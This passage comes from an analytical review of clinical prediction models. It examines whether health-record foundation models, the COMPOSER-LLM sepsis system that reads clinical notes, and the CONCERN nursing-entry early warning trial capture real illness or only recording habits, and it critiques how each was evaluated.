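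Deaths can also be missing. Nagarathnam and colleagues explain that hospitals consistently record deaths on their premises but may never learn of a death at home. If no death is recorded, the patient's sequence in the model continues with six-month time tokens, whether the patient is healthy, has moved to another health system or has died elsewhere. A low predicted risk of death could therefore partly reflect a low chance that the death would be recorded.

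This matters much less for planning care than for telling a doctor whether a patient is getting worse. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to keep free needs a forecast of admissions, including those that depend on local habits.

It also matters when a doctor wants to compare treatments. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) describes newer models that treat clinical actions as separate inputs, so changing the actions changes the simulated future. But doctors give pantoprazole to people with stomach problems, so the records of those who take it may contain more stomach bleeding even if the drug helps prevent it. Simulating Mrs. Hale's future with and without pantoprazole could therefore make the drug look harmful. Nagarathnam and colleagues caution that predicting what follows a treatment change doesn't measure the effect of the change.

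### The case for scale

The developers mainly argue that a large enough model can learn to infer much of the missing detail. For example, a pantoprazole order suggests that Mrs. Hale's doctor suspected a stomach problem, and no further visits for chest pain would suggest that the pain had ended. Epic says it designed Curiosity to improve as it receives more data and more types of data.

The results support at least part of this argument. Across 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or outperformed models trained for a single task, and it improved as Waxler and colleagues made it larger. It predicted a new code for chronic heart failure within a year of a change in cholesterol treatment with an AUROC of 0.93, although a task-specific model did better.

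However, the task-specific models used the same structured data and predicted the same coded outcomes. Comet's results therefore show that it uses the record well, but they don't show that the record contains enough information. The successor's improvements also suggest that more detailed laboratory data helps. Its predictions of four laboratory values had 18% to 46% less error than the earlier version's, after Epic divided results into 30 bands instead of 10 and corrected their timing. For six new diagnoses, AUROC changed by between −1.7% and +1.9%. Epic also made the model about four times larger and changed its training, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

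Structured data seldom record directly how well patients function, but how often patients have tests can give some indication. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) studied 297,861 Americans. Results for albumin, a blood protein, were missing for 32.1% of those who later developed functional impairment and 51.4% of the others. A model could use this difference to identify people at risk, but only those who see a doctor often enough to be tested.

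### Tests that could separate the two explanations

A model can achieve a high AUROC for coded outcomes by learning either how illness develops or how staff record it. *Medical world models* argues that developers need to separate the two as far as possible, and these tests would help.

| Test | Expected result if the entries are good substitutes for missing detail | Expected result if the model mainly predicts recording |
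|---|---|---|
| Compare predictions with an assessment that everyone receives on a fixed date | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls |
| Remove everything from the first test or referral for the disease onwards | Some early warning remains | Little or none remains |
| Use the model where staff order tests and assign codes differently | Accuracy changes little | Accuracy falls |
| Take patients with the same predicted risk and compare those whose notes describe recovery with those whose notes describe decline | Outcomes are similar | Outcomes differ |

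Delphi-2M did fairly well on a version of the third test. Without retraining, its average AUROC was 0.67 in 1.93 million Danish people, compared with 0.69 in a similar test in UK Biobank. The Danish data came from national hospital and death registers and lacked information on smoking, alcohol or weight. Much of what the model learned must therefore apply beyond one British research project, although doctors in both countries may delay or omit the same diagnoses.

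Some models transfer less well. *Clin-JEPA* cites a next-token model by Burkhart et al. that performed worse at a second hospital than at the one where they trained it. This drop in performance is a warning, but it could come from differences between the patients as well as differences in how the hospitals record care.

The first test is the most direct because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing the illness. Jeong and colleagues used UK Biobank's routine blood tests this way for other kinds of model, and the same method would work for Curiosity. A hospital could give every older patient a walking test a month after discharge, then check whether the model had predicted who would have difficulty. Mrs. Hale would take the test even if nobody had coded her need for a walking frame.

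## Experiments and trials that add notes or nurses' observations

To test whether notes improve predictions, researchers need to compare two versions of a model that differ only in whether they include notes. They should fit both to data from the same patients, because a model fitted to a group of patients will often beat a ready-made score on similar patients, even without a new kind of information.

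### A language model that reads notes when a score is uncertain

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues came close to this design in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025). They added notes to COMPOSER, a neural network that two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego were already using to predict whether sepsis would begin within four hours. COMPOSER itself uses vital signs, laboratory results, medicines, earlier illnesses, age and sex.

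Some earlier sepsis models converted each note into an embedding and used it as one more input. Shashikumar and colleagues argue that this can miss important details and give too much weight to copied text. Their combined system, COMPOSER-LLM, looks for individual findings instead:

1. COMPOSER scores each patient every hour from structured data. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert, and a score below 0.5 does not.
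2. For a score in between, software searches the notes written so far for passages about each of 51 findings, such as fever, abdominal pain or an altered mental state.
3. A language model reads the passages and answers yes or no for each finding. It does this three times, and the majority answer counts.
4. A calculator uses the answers to rank severe sepsis and 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure, by probability.
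5. The system raises an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also found a "suspicion of bacterial infection".

The calculator in step 4 uses Bayes' rule. For a condition D and findings s₁ to sₙ:

P(D | s₁, …, sₙ) = P(D) × P(s₁ | D) × … × P(sₙ | D) / P(s₁, …, sₙ)

Suppose severe sepsis and heart failure are equally common. Fever occurs in 70% of patients with severe sepsis and 5% of those with heart failure, and low blood pressure occurs in 50% and 20%, respectively. A patient with both findings is then 35 times as likely to have severe sepsis as heart failure (0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, compared with 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01). This multiplication assumes that the findings are independent among patients with the same condition. Fever and a fast heartbeat often occur together, so the calculator may count some of the same evidence twice.

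The language model in COMPOSER-LLM can output only yes or no for each symptom. For Mrs. Hale's Monday note, it should output yes for chest pain and no for breathlessness. But it would also output no for breathlessness if the note had never mentioned her breathing. COMPOSER-LLM can therefore recover symptoms that nobody coded, but, like diagnosis codes, it doesn't distinguish a symptom the patient denied from one the note never mentioned.

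#### Fewer false alarms, but no more cases found

Shashikumar and colleagues tested the system on past visits from late 2023, then ran it on 754 visits in May and June 2024 without showing the alerts to staff. They compared three versions at fixed thresholds instead of by AUROC. One version used the notes only to estimate how likely sepsis was, without ranking other conditions.

| | Structured data only | With notes, sepsis only | With notes, ranked conditions |
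|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, past visits | 72.9% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| PPV, past visits | 22.6% | 31.9% | 52.9% |
| False alarms per 100 patient-hours, past visits | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Sensitivity, silent test | 70.8% | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| PPV, silent test | 25.1% | 36.3% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per 100 patient-hours, silent test | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The notes reduced false alarms but made almost no difference to how many cases the system caught. In the silent test, all three versions caught about 98 of the 139 patients with sepsis. Based on the figures, the version without notes also flagged about 290 patients who did not have sepsis, compared with about 70 for the version that ranked conditions.

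However, the scoring rules favoured the version that ranked conditions. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis was ranked first. If severe sepsis was ranked third for a patient without it, the live system could still raise a false alarm, which the evaluation would not count. The version that didn't rank conditions probably avoids this problem, so its smaller gain in PPV, about 10 percentage points, is the safer estimate.

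The system could hardly have found many more cases, because the language model reads notes only when the structured data have already given a score of at least 0.5. It would never read a worrying nursing note about a patient with normal measurements. Shashikumar and colleagues also included only patients whose score had exceeded 0.5 at least once. If some patients with sepsis never reached that score, the system caught less than 70% of all sepsis cases.

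It is also unclear how much of the gain came from information missing from the tables. Many of the 51 findings, such as fever, a fast heartbeat and a high lactate level, are usually in the tables as exact numbers. Others, such as abdominal pain or exposure to heat, are more likely to be only in the notes. The researchers could have tested this by first giving the calculator only the findings available in the tables, then adding those from the notes.

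"Suspicion of bacterial infection" is a different kind of finding, because a doctor who writes it has already considered infection. The researchers stopped making predictions once a patient had received antibiotics, but they didn't exclude notes in which a doctor had already mentioned a possible infection, so some alerts may only have repeated the doctor's view. A test like the one Kamran and colleagues ran on the Epic model would exclude notes written after the first mention of infection.

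The same requirement affects how to interpret the false alarms. Two of the paper's authors, both doctors, reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 patients (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the alerts were useful even for patients who didn't develop sepsis. They may be right, but for scores between 0.5 and 0.75 the system alerted only if it had found such a suspicion in the notes, so the share was likely to be high anyway.

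The researchers also tried asking the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis, again only for scores in the uncertain range. Sensitivity fell to 34.4%, with a PPV of 35.1%. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, is far weaker than current models, so a newer one might do better.

#### After staff began to see the alerts

The two emergency departments switched from COMPOSER to COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the 20 months before the switch with the eight months after it. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 25% to 30% of alerts before the switch and 18% to 22% after it. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 minutes to 112 minutes, but this difference could be due to chance.

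Alerts rose from about 127 a month in the first period (2,539 in total) to about 247 a month in the much shorter second period (1,978 in total). So although clinicians dismissed a smaller share, the number they dismissed in this way probably rose from about 35 to about 50 a month. The abstract doesn't explain the increase in alerts. The departments may have been busier, or the live system may have produced many of the false alarms that the earlier scoring rules left out.

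The abstract reports no deaths or other patient outcomes, so it doesn't show whether adding notes saves lives. Shashikumar and colleagues mention that the original COMPOSER was associated with a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis, but that version didn't use notes. That result, too, came from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

### When more codes add almost nothing

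More data doesn't always improve a prediction, especially if the model already has similar data. *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions Using Limited Structured Electronic Health Record* (Khezrimotlagh, 2026) compared short and long lists of codes for 50,000 emergency visits in New York State. Both versions included an index of long-term illness. The short version also had the first five diagnosis codes and the first five procedure codes, while the long version had up to 134 codes.

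The best model using the short list had an AUROC of 0.560, and the best using the long list had 0.570. This small difference may not be due to the extra codes, because the two models were of different types. The short list did as well as or better than the long one in three of the four model types tested.

Neither version included clinical notes. The model that scored 0.570 was a small language model, but it read text that software had generated from the codes. The software used full descriptions for procedures but only broad chapter titles for diagnoses, which removed much of the detail in the diagnosis codes. The index of illness also seems to have been calculated from all the diagnosis codes, which would have given the short version some of the long version's information.

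Despite the paper's title, the outcome was another emergency visit within 30 days, whether or not the hospital admitted the patient. Such visits may depend on how well patients can manage at home, which codes rarely record. Mrs. Hale's difficulty walking might cause a return visit, though her daughter might prevent one. The experiment suggests that more codes of the same kind add little to this prediction, but it can't show whether notes would add more.

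### How often nurses make entries

Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) point out in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* that nurses often recognize that a patient is getting worse by intuition rather than from routine vital signs. A worried nurse may write about the concern in a note, but may also check the patient more often. Each check leaves entries in the tables, so a model may be able to detect some of the nurse's concern by counting them.

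Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, compared predictions from three sets of inputs for 63,285 intensive care stays in the eICU database. In 3,420 of these stays (5.4%), the patient died or had a cardiac arrest. All inputs were recorded at least 12 hours before death, cardiac arrest or discharge.

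The vital-sign model was the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), a points system based on blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. The second model used only the number of vital signs, medication orders and notes over 24 hours, not their values. The third used these counts and the points for each part of MEWS. The F-measure in the table is the F1 score.

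| Inputs | Sensitivity | PPV | F-measure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs (MEWS) | 24% | 12% | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Number of entries | 23% | 19% | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The model that used both kinds of input gave about three false alarms for each correct one, compared with seven for MEWS. The number of entries predicted deterioration about as well as MEWS, even though the model had no information about whether the measurements were normal. Some of what nurses notice can therefore reach a model through structured data, without software that reads notes.

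But the comparison with MEWS is uneven, because MEWS had fixed points and a fixed cut-off, while Wan and colleagues fitted the other two models to patients from the same database. Some of the gain from 0.67 to 0.71 could have come from weighting the vital signs better. A fairer comparison would have fitted a model to the MEWS points alone. The gain from adding vital signs to the counts is more convincing, because the researchers fitted both of those models.

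The time window may also have made the counts look more useful than they would be on a ward. For patients who survived, the window was 36 to 12 hours before discharge, when many were probably recovering and needed fewer checks. A live model would also have to score survivors on their worst days, when nurses were checking them often. The test therefore shows that entries are more frequent before a death or cardiac arrest than before a discharge. That is an easier distinction than the one nurses need.

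Patients who deteriorated had more entries of nearly every kind. They averaged 37.5 heart rate entries, compared with 24.7 for the others, but both groups averaged 1.3 notes. The content of the notes may still have differed, but the model received only the number of notes.

Wan and colleagues also tried grouping patients by the hourly pattern of their entries. This predicted deterioration no better than chance, with a PPV of 3% in test groups where about 3% of patients deteriorated. The total number of entries was useful, but their hourly pattern was not, at least with this method and so few entries per hour.

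### CONCERN, a trial of nurses' recording patterns

A warning system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) uses the same idea with more detailed inputs. The inputs for version 2.0 include both structured data and text (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021, *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*).

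| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| How often nurses measure each of five vital signs, and whether they measure all five together or only one | Flowsheet entries |
| How often nurses attach a comment to a vital sign | Number of comments |
| "As needed" drugs given and scheduled drugs withheld | Medication records |
| Whether a nurse has written a note | Number of notes |
| 21 topics in nursing notes, such as chest pain, abnormal mental state, fall risk and general concern | Text of notes |
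| Month, day of the week, hour and time in hospital | Timestamps |

Most of these inputs show what nurses did, not what they measured. For example, nurses told the developers that a comment on oxygen saturation often means they are increasing a patient's oxygen to keep the reading normal. A patient with a saturation of 97% may therefore be getting worse, and the presence of a comment can be a sign of this even if no software reads its text. The model also separates entries made at common times from those made at unusual times.

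The trial used version 1.5, which may have had a different list of inputs. This version analysed the previous 24 hours of data every hour (Rossetti, 2024, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*). One sign of concern was a nurse checking vital signs every two hours when the ward required a check only every six. Another was a nurse withholding metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate was about 60 instead of the usual 90.

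The trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), also lists the content of nursing notes among the inputs. The later trial report describes patterns from both "structured and narrative documentation". CONCERN therefore uses more than tabular data, but it is not a simple test of adding notes.

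#### What happened in the trial

The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems in the northeastern United States. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, a preprint by Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), described the trial before *Nature Medicine* published it in April 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, half to show the CONCERN score and half to continue usual care. In the units that showed the score, nurses and doctors could see a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name.

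The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. The hazard ratios in the preprint's results table compare how quickly each event occurred in the two groups. A value below 1 means the event was less common with CONCERN, after adjusting for differences between patients.

| Outcome | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
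| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Cardiac or respiratory arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (0.66 to 1.08) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Discharged alive | 30,754 | 25,521 | 1.11 (1.09 to 1.13) |

The risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. Before adjustment, 0.55% of patients died in the CONCERN group and 0.95% in the usual-care group, about one fewer death for every 250 stays. Stays were also shorter. The preprint reports an 11.2% reduction, but its adjusted ratio of 0.914 corresponds to a reduction of 8.6%, which is consistent with its average stays of 6.6 days with CONCERN and 7.2 days with usual care.

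Patients in the CONCERN group were more likely to move to intensive care unexpectedly. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that earlier transfers gave staff more time to prevent deaths. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it separately.

#### Which deaths the trial counted

The five rows in the table add up to the number of stays in each group, so each stay appears only once, under its first event. A patient who developed sepsis, moved to intensive care and then died would appear under sepsis. The 181 and 265 deaths therefore count only patients who died without first having one of the other events, not all patients who died.

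CONCERN increased transfers to intensive care. If a patient who would have died on the ward died in intensive care instead, the first row would not count that death, so the lower figure could reflect fewer deaths, more transfers before death, or both. In CONCERN's favour, a smaller share of its patients had any of the four harmful events (6.9% compared with 8.4%, before adjustment). The total number of deaths in each group would show whether fewer patients died.

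Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order, or who moved to comfort care, before any of the trial's events. Many hospital patients have such an order by the time they die. If the alerts led doctors to discuss these orders earlier, more dying patients would have been excluded from the CONCERN group, which would make its death rate look lower.

The groups also differed at the start. The usual-care group included 12 intensive care units, compared with nine in the CONCERN group, and its patients had slightly more long-term illness. The researchers adjusted for both differences. Because the trial was randomized, it provides stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparisons of COMPOSER, but it is still unclear how the trial counted deaths.

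#### What the trial can show about nurses' data

Even if CONCERN saved lives, the trial can't show that its use of nurses' data was the reason. Staff in the units that showed the score also received training, posters and pocket cards, and could open a screen with the reasons for each score and a graph of how it had changed. Usual-care units had no comparable new display. To isolate the effect of nurses' data, a trial would need a third group of units with the same icon and training but a score based only on vital signs.

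Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* presents CONCERN's lead of "nearly two days" over other scores as a result of the trial, but the preprint cites the 2021 analysis of past records for this 42-hour figure. In that analysis, a high CONCERN score was about as informative about an event 48 hours later as a high vital-sign score was about an event six hours later. The 42 hours is the difference between these two times and does not measure the average extra warning that staff received for each patient.

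The events in that analysis included calls to the rapid response team. A nurse who is worried enough to take extra measurements may also call the team, so CONCERN could be predicting the nurse's next decision as well as the patient's condition. That would still be useful if it brought a doctor to the bedside sooner, but less useful for finding patients whom nobody was worried about.

### What clinicians can see and feel at the bedside

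Hospitals can also record clinicians' observations directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. In *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need*, Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026) compared simple observations with the original National Early Warning Score (NEWS). They studied 4,581 patients at a Californian hospital between 2013 and 2018, all ill enough that staff had called the rapid response team.

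On arrival, the team's nurse filled in a form before anyone began treatment. Eight items predicted death within 24 hours:

- jaundice (yellow skin)
- extra oxygen
- slow return of colour to a pressed fingertip
- a cold body or limb
- laboured breathing
- an altered mental state
- dry skin
- ashen, blue or mottled skin

A model that combined all eight observations had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.704 for NEWS. A model with only four observations (altered mental state, laboured breathing, slow colour return and cold skin) had an AUROC of 0.751. Two of the 520 patients with none of these four signs died within 24 hours (0.4%), compared with 116 of the 857 patients with two or more (13.5%).

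The comparison favours the new model, as the one with MEWS did in the intensive care experiment. Sebat and colleagues tested the model on the same patients they fitted it to, whereas NEWS had fixed points. NEWS was also at a disadvantage because 93% of the patients already scored 5 or more, which left few low scores to help tell patients apart. The researchers excluded 29% of the original patients, mostly because of missing data, and the excluded patients were somewhat more likely to die within 24 hours.

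The two sets of inputs also overlap, because NEWS already includes extra oxygen and mental state. The more interesting additions are the feel and colour of the skin and the effort of breathing, which NEWS leaves out. Sebat and colleagues didn't combine these with the NEWS measurements, so the experiment doesn't show how much these signs would add to an existing warning system.

It also can't show whether the observations would have given an earlier warning, because someone had already called the team for every patient. Testing that would require nurses to record the same observations regularly for all patients on a ward, including those who seemed well.

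Still, most of these observations don't need to be in a note. The form required an answer about laboured breathing, so "no" meant that the nurse had judged the breathing normal. But jaundice and skin colour came from free-text descriptions, and the researchers couldn't tell whether an unmentioned sign was absent. A short form can therefore record the absence of a sign more clearly than a note that a computer must later interpret.

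Asking nurses to record extra observations gives them more work. CONCERN's developers chose inputs from existing records partly to avoid this. Hospitals can also act on some concerns without a prediction model. Under Martha's Rule in the United Kingdom, anyone alarmed about a patient, including a relative, can request an urgent review.

### New risks from notes and nurses' entries

#### Notes that arrive late

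A note can improve a prediction only after someone has written it. COMPOSER-LLM starts making predictions two hours after a patient first sees a triage nurse, and it needs a doctor's note, progress note or scan report. In the silent test, half of the patients with sepsis developed it within 2.3 hours of triage. The researchers say they excluded patients who had sepsis before predictions began, but their table shows that a quarter of the onset times were 1.2 hours or less, so some of these patients may have remained in the data.

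The silent test used unfinished notes, and its results were similar to those from past visits, which is encouraging. But both tests excluded the hours before any suitable note existed, so they measure how well the system works only after that point and don't show how many patients become ill earlier.

Shashikumar and colleagues suggest asking staff directly for key facts, such as whether they suspect an infection, or transcribing conversations as they happen. Either method could supply the information sooner, but answering questions would add to the staff's work.

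#### Errors in extraction

CIDRAP's *Study highlights potential use of artificial intelligence to aid in sepsis diagnosis* reports that a language model extracted symptoms from the admission notes of more than 93,000 patients as accurately as doctors who read the charts. But accurate extraction only reproduces what is in the notes, including any false denials or copied text.

Small error rates also add up when a language model answers many questions about each patient. If the model gets 10% of answers wrong and its errors are independent, taking the majority of three answers to each question, as COMPOSER-LLM does, lowers the error rate to 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If each patient is checked for 51 findings, about three-quarters of patients would still have at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.972⁵¹).

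Real errors are often not random. If a model misunderstands an abbreviation, it will probably do so all three times, so the majority answer will also be wrong. Many such mistakes may not change the final ranking, but an error about suspected infection could create or cancel an alert by itself.

The search for relevant passages can cause a different error. For each finding, COMPOSER-LLM gives the language model only the five passages that best match the question. If a search for pain found Mrs. Hale's Monday note but missed Tuesday's "pain resolved overnight", the model would answer that she had pain. This error is less likely in a short emergency visit with few notes than in a long hospital stay. A developer could reduce the risk by including each passage's date and checking the latest note separately.

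#### Dependence on local habits

A system that works with one hospital's notes may do worse with another's. In *Data Representation Structure to Support Clinical Decision-Making*, a clinician from a children's intensive care unit says some people write good notes and others don't. A language model may handle differences in wording, but it can't recover observations that local staff never write down. Both evaluations of COMPOSER-LLM come from the same two emergency departments, so they can't show how well it would work elsewhere.

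Counting nurses' entries avoids some problems with language, but the counts depend on how wards organize their work. If a hospital starts requiring vital signs every four hours instead of every six, the minimum number of daily checks rises from four to six, even though the nurses are no more worried. A model that treats frequent checks as a sign of danger could then raise more false alarms until its developers adjust it. A shortage of nurses could make the model raise too few alarms if staff had no time for extra checks on patients they were worried about.

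There is some evidence that the method can work across hospitals. Wan and colleagues report that an earlier model based on nurses' entries performed well with data from many American hospitals. During its development, CONCERN also ran at two health systems with different record software. Neither result guarantees that a model would keep working after a ward changed its rules.

The alerts could also change the behaviour that the model measures. A nurse who sees a red icon may check the patient more often, and those extra checks could keep the icon red. CONCERN's developers expected that recording habits might change and planned to update the model every three months. After reviewing data from the first health system, they decided no update was necessary and used the same version throughout the trial.
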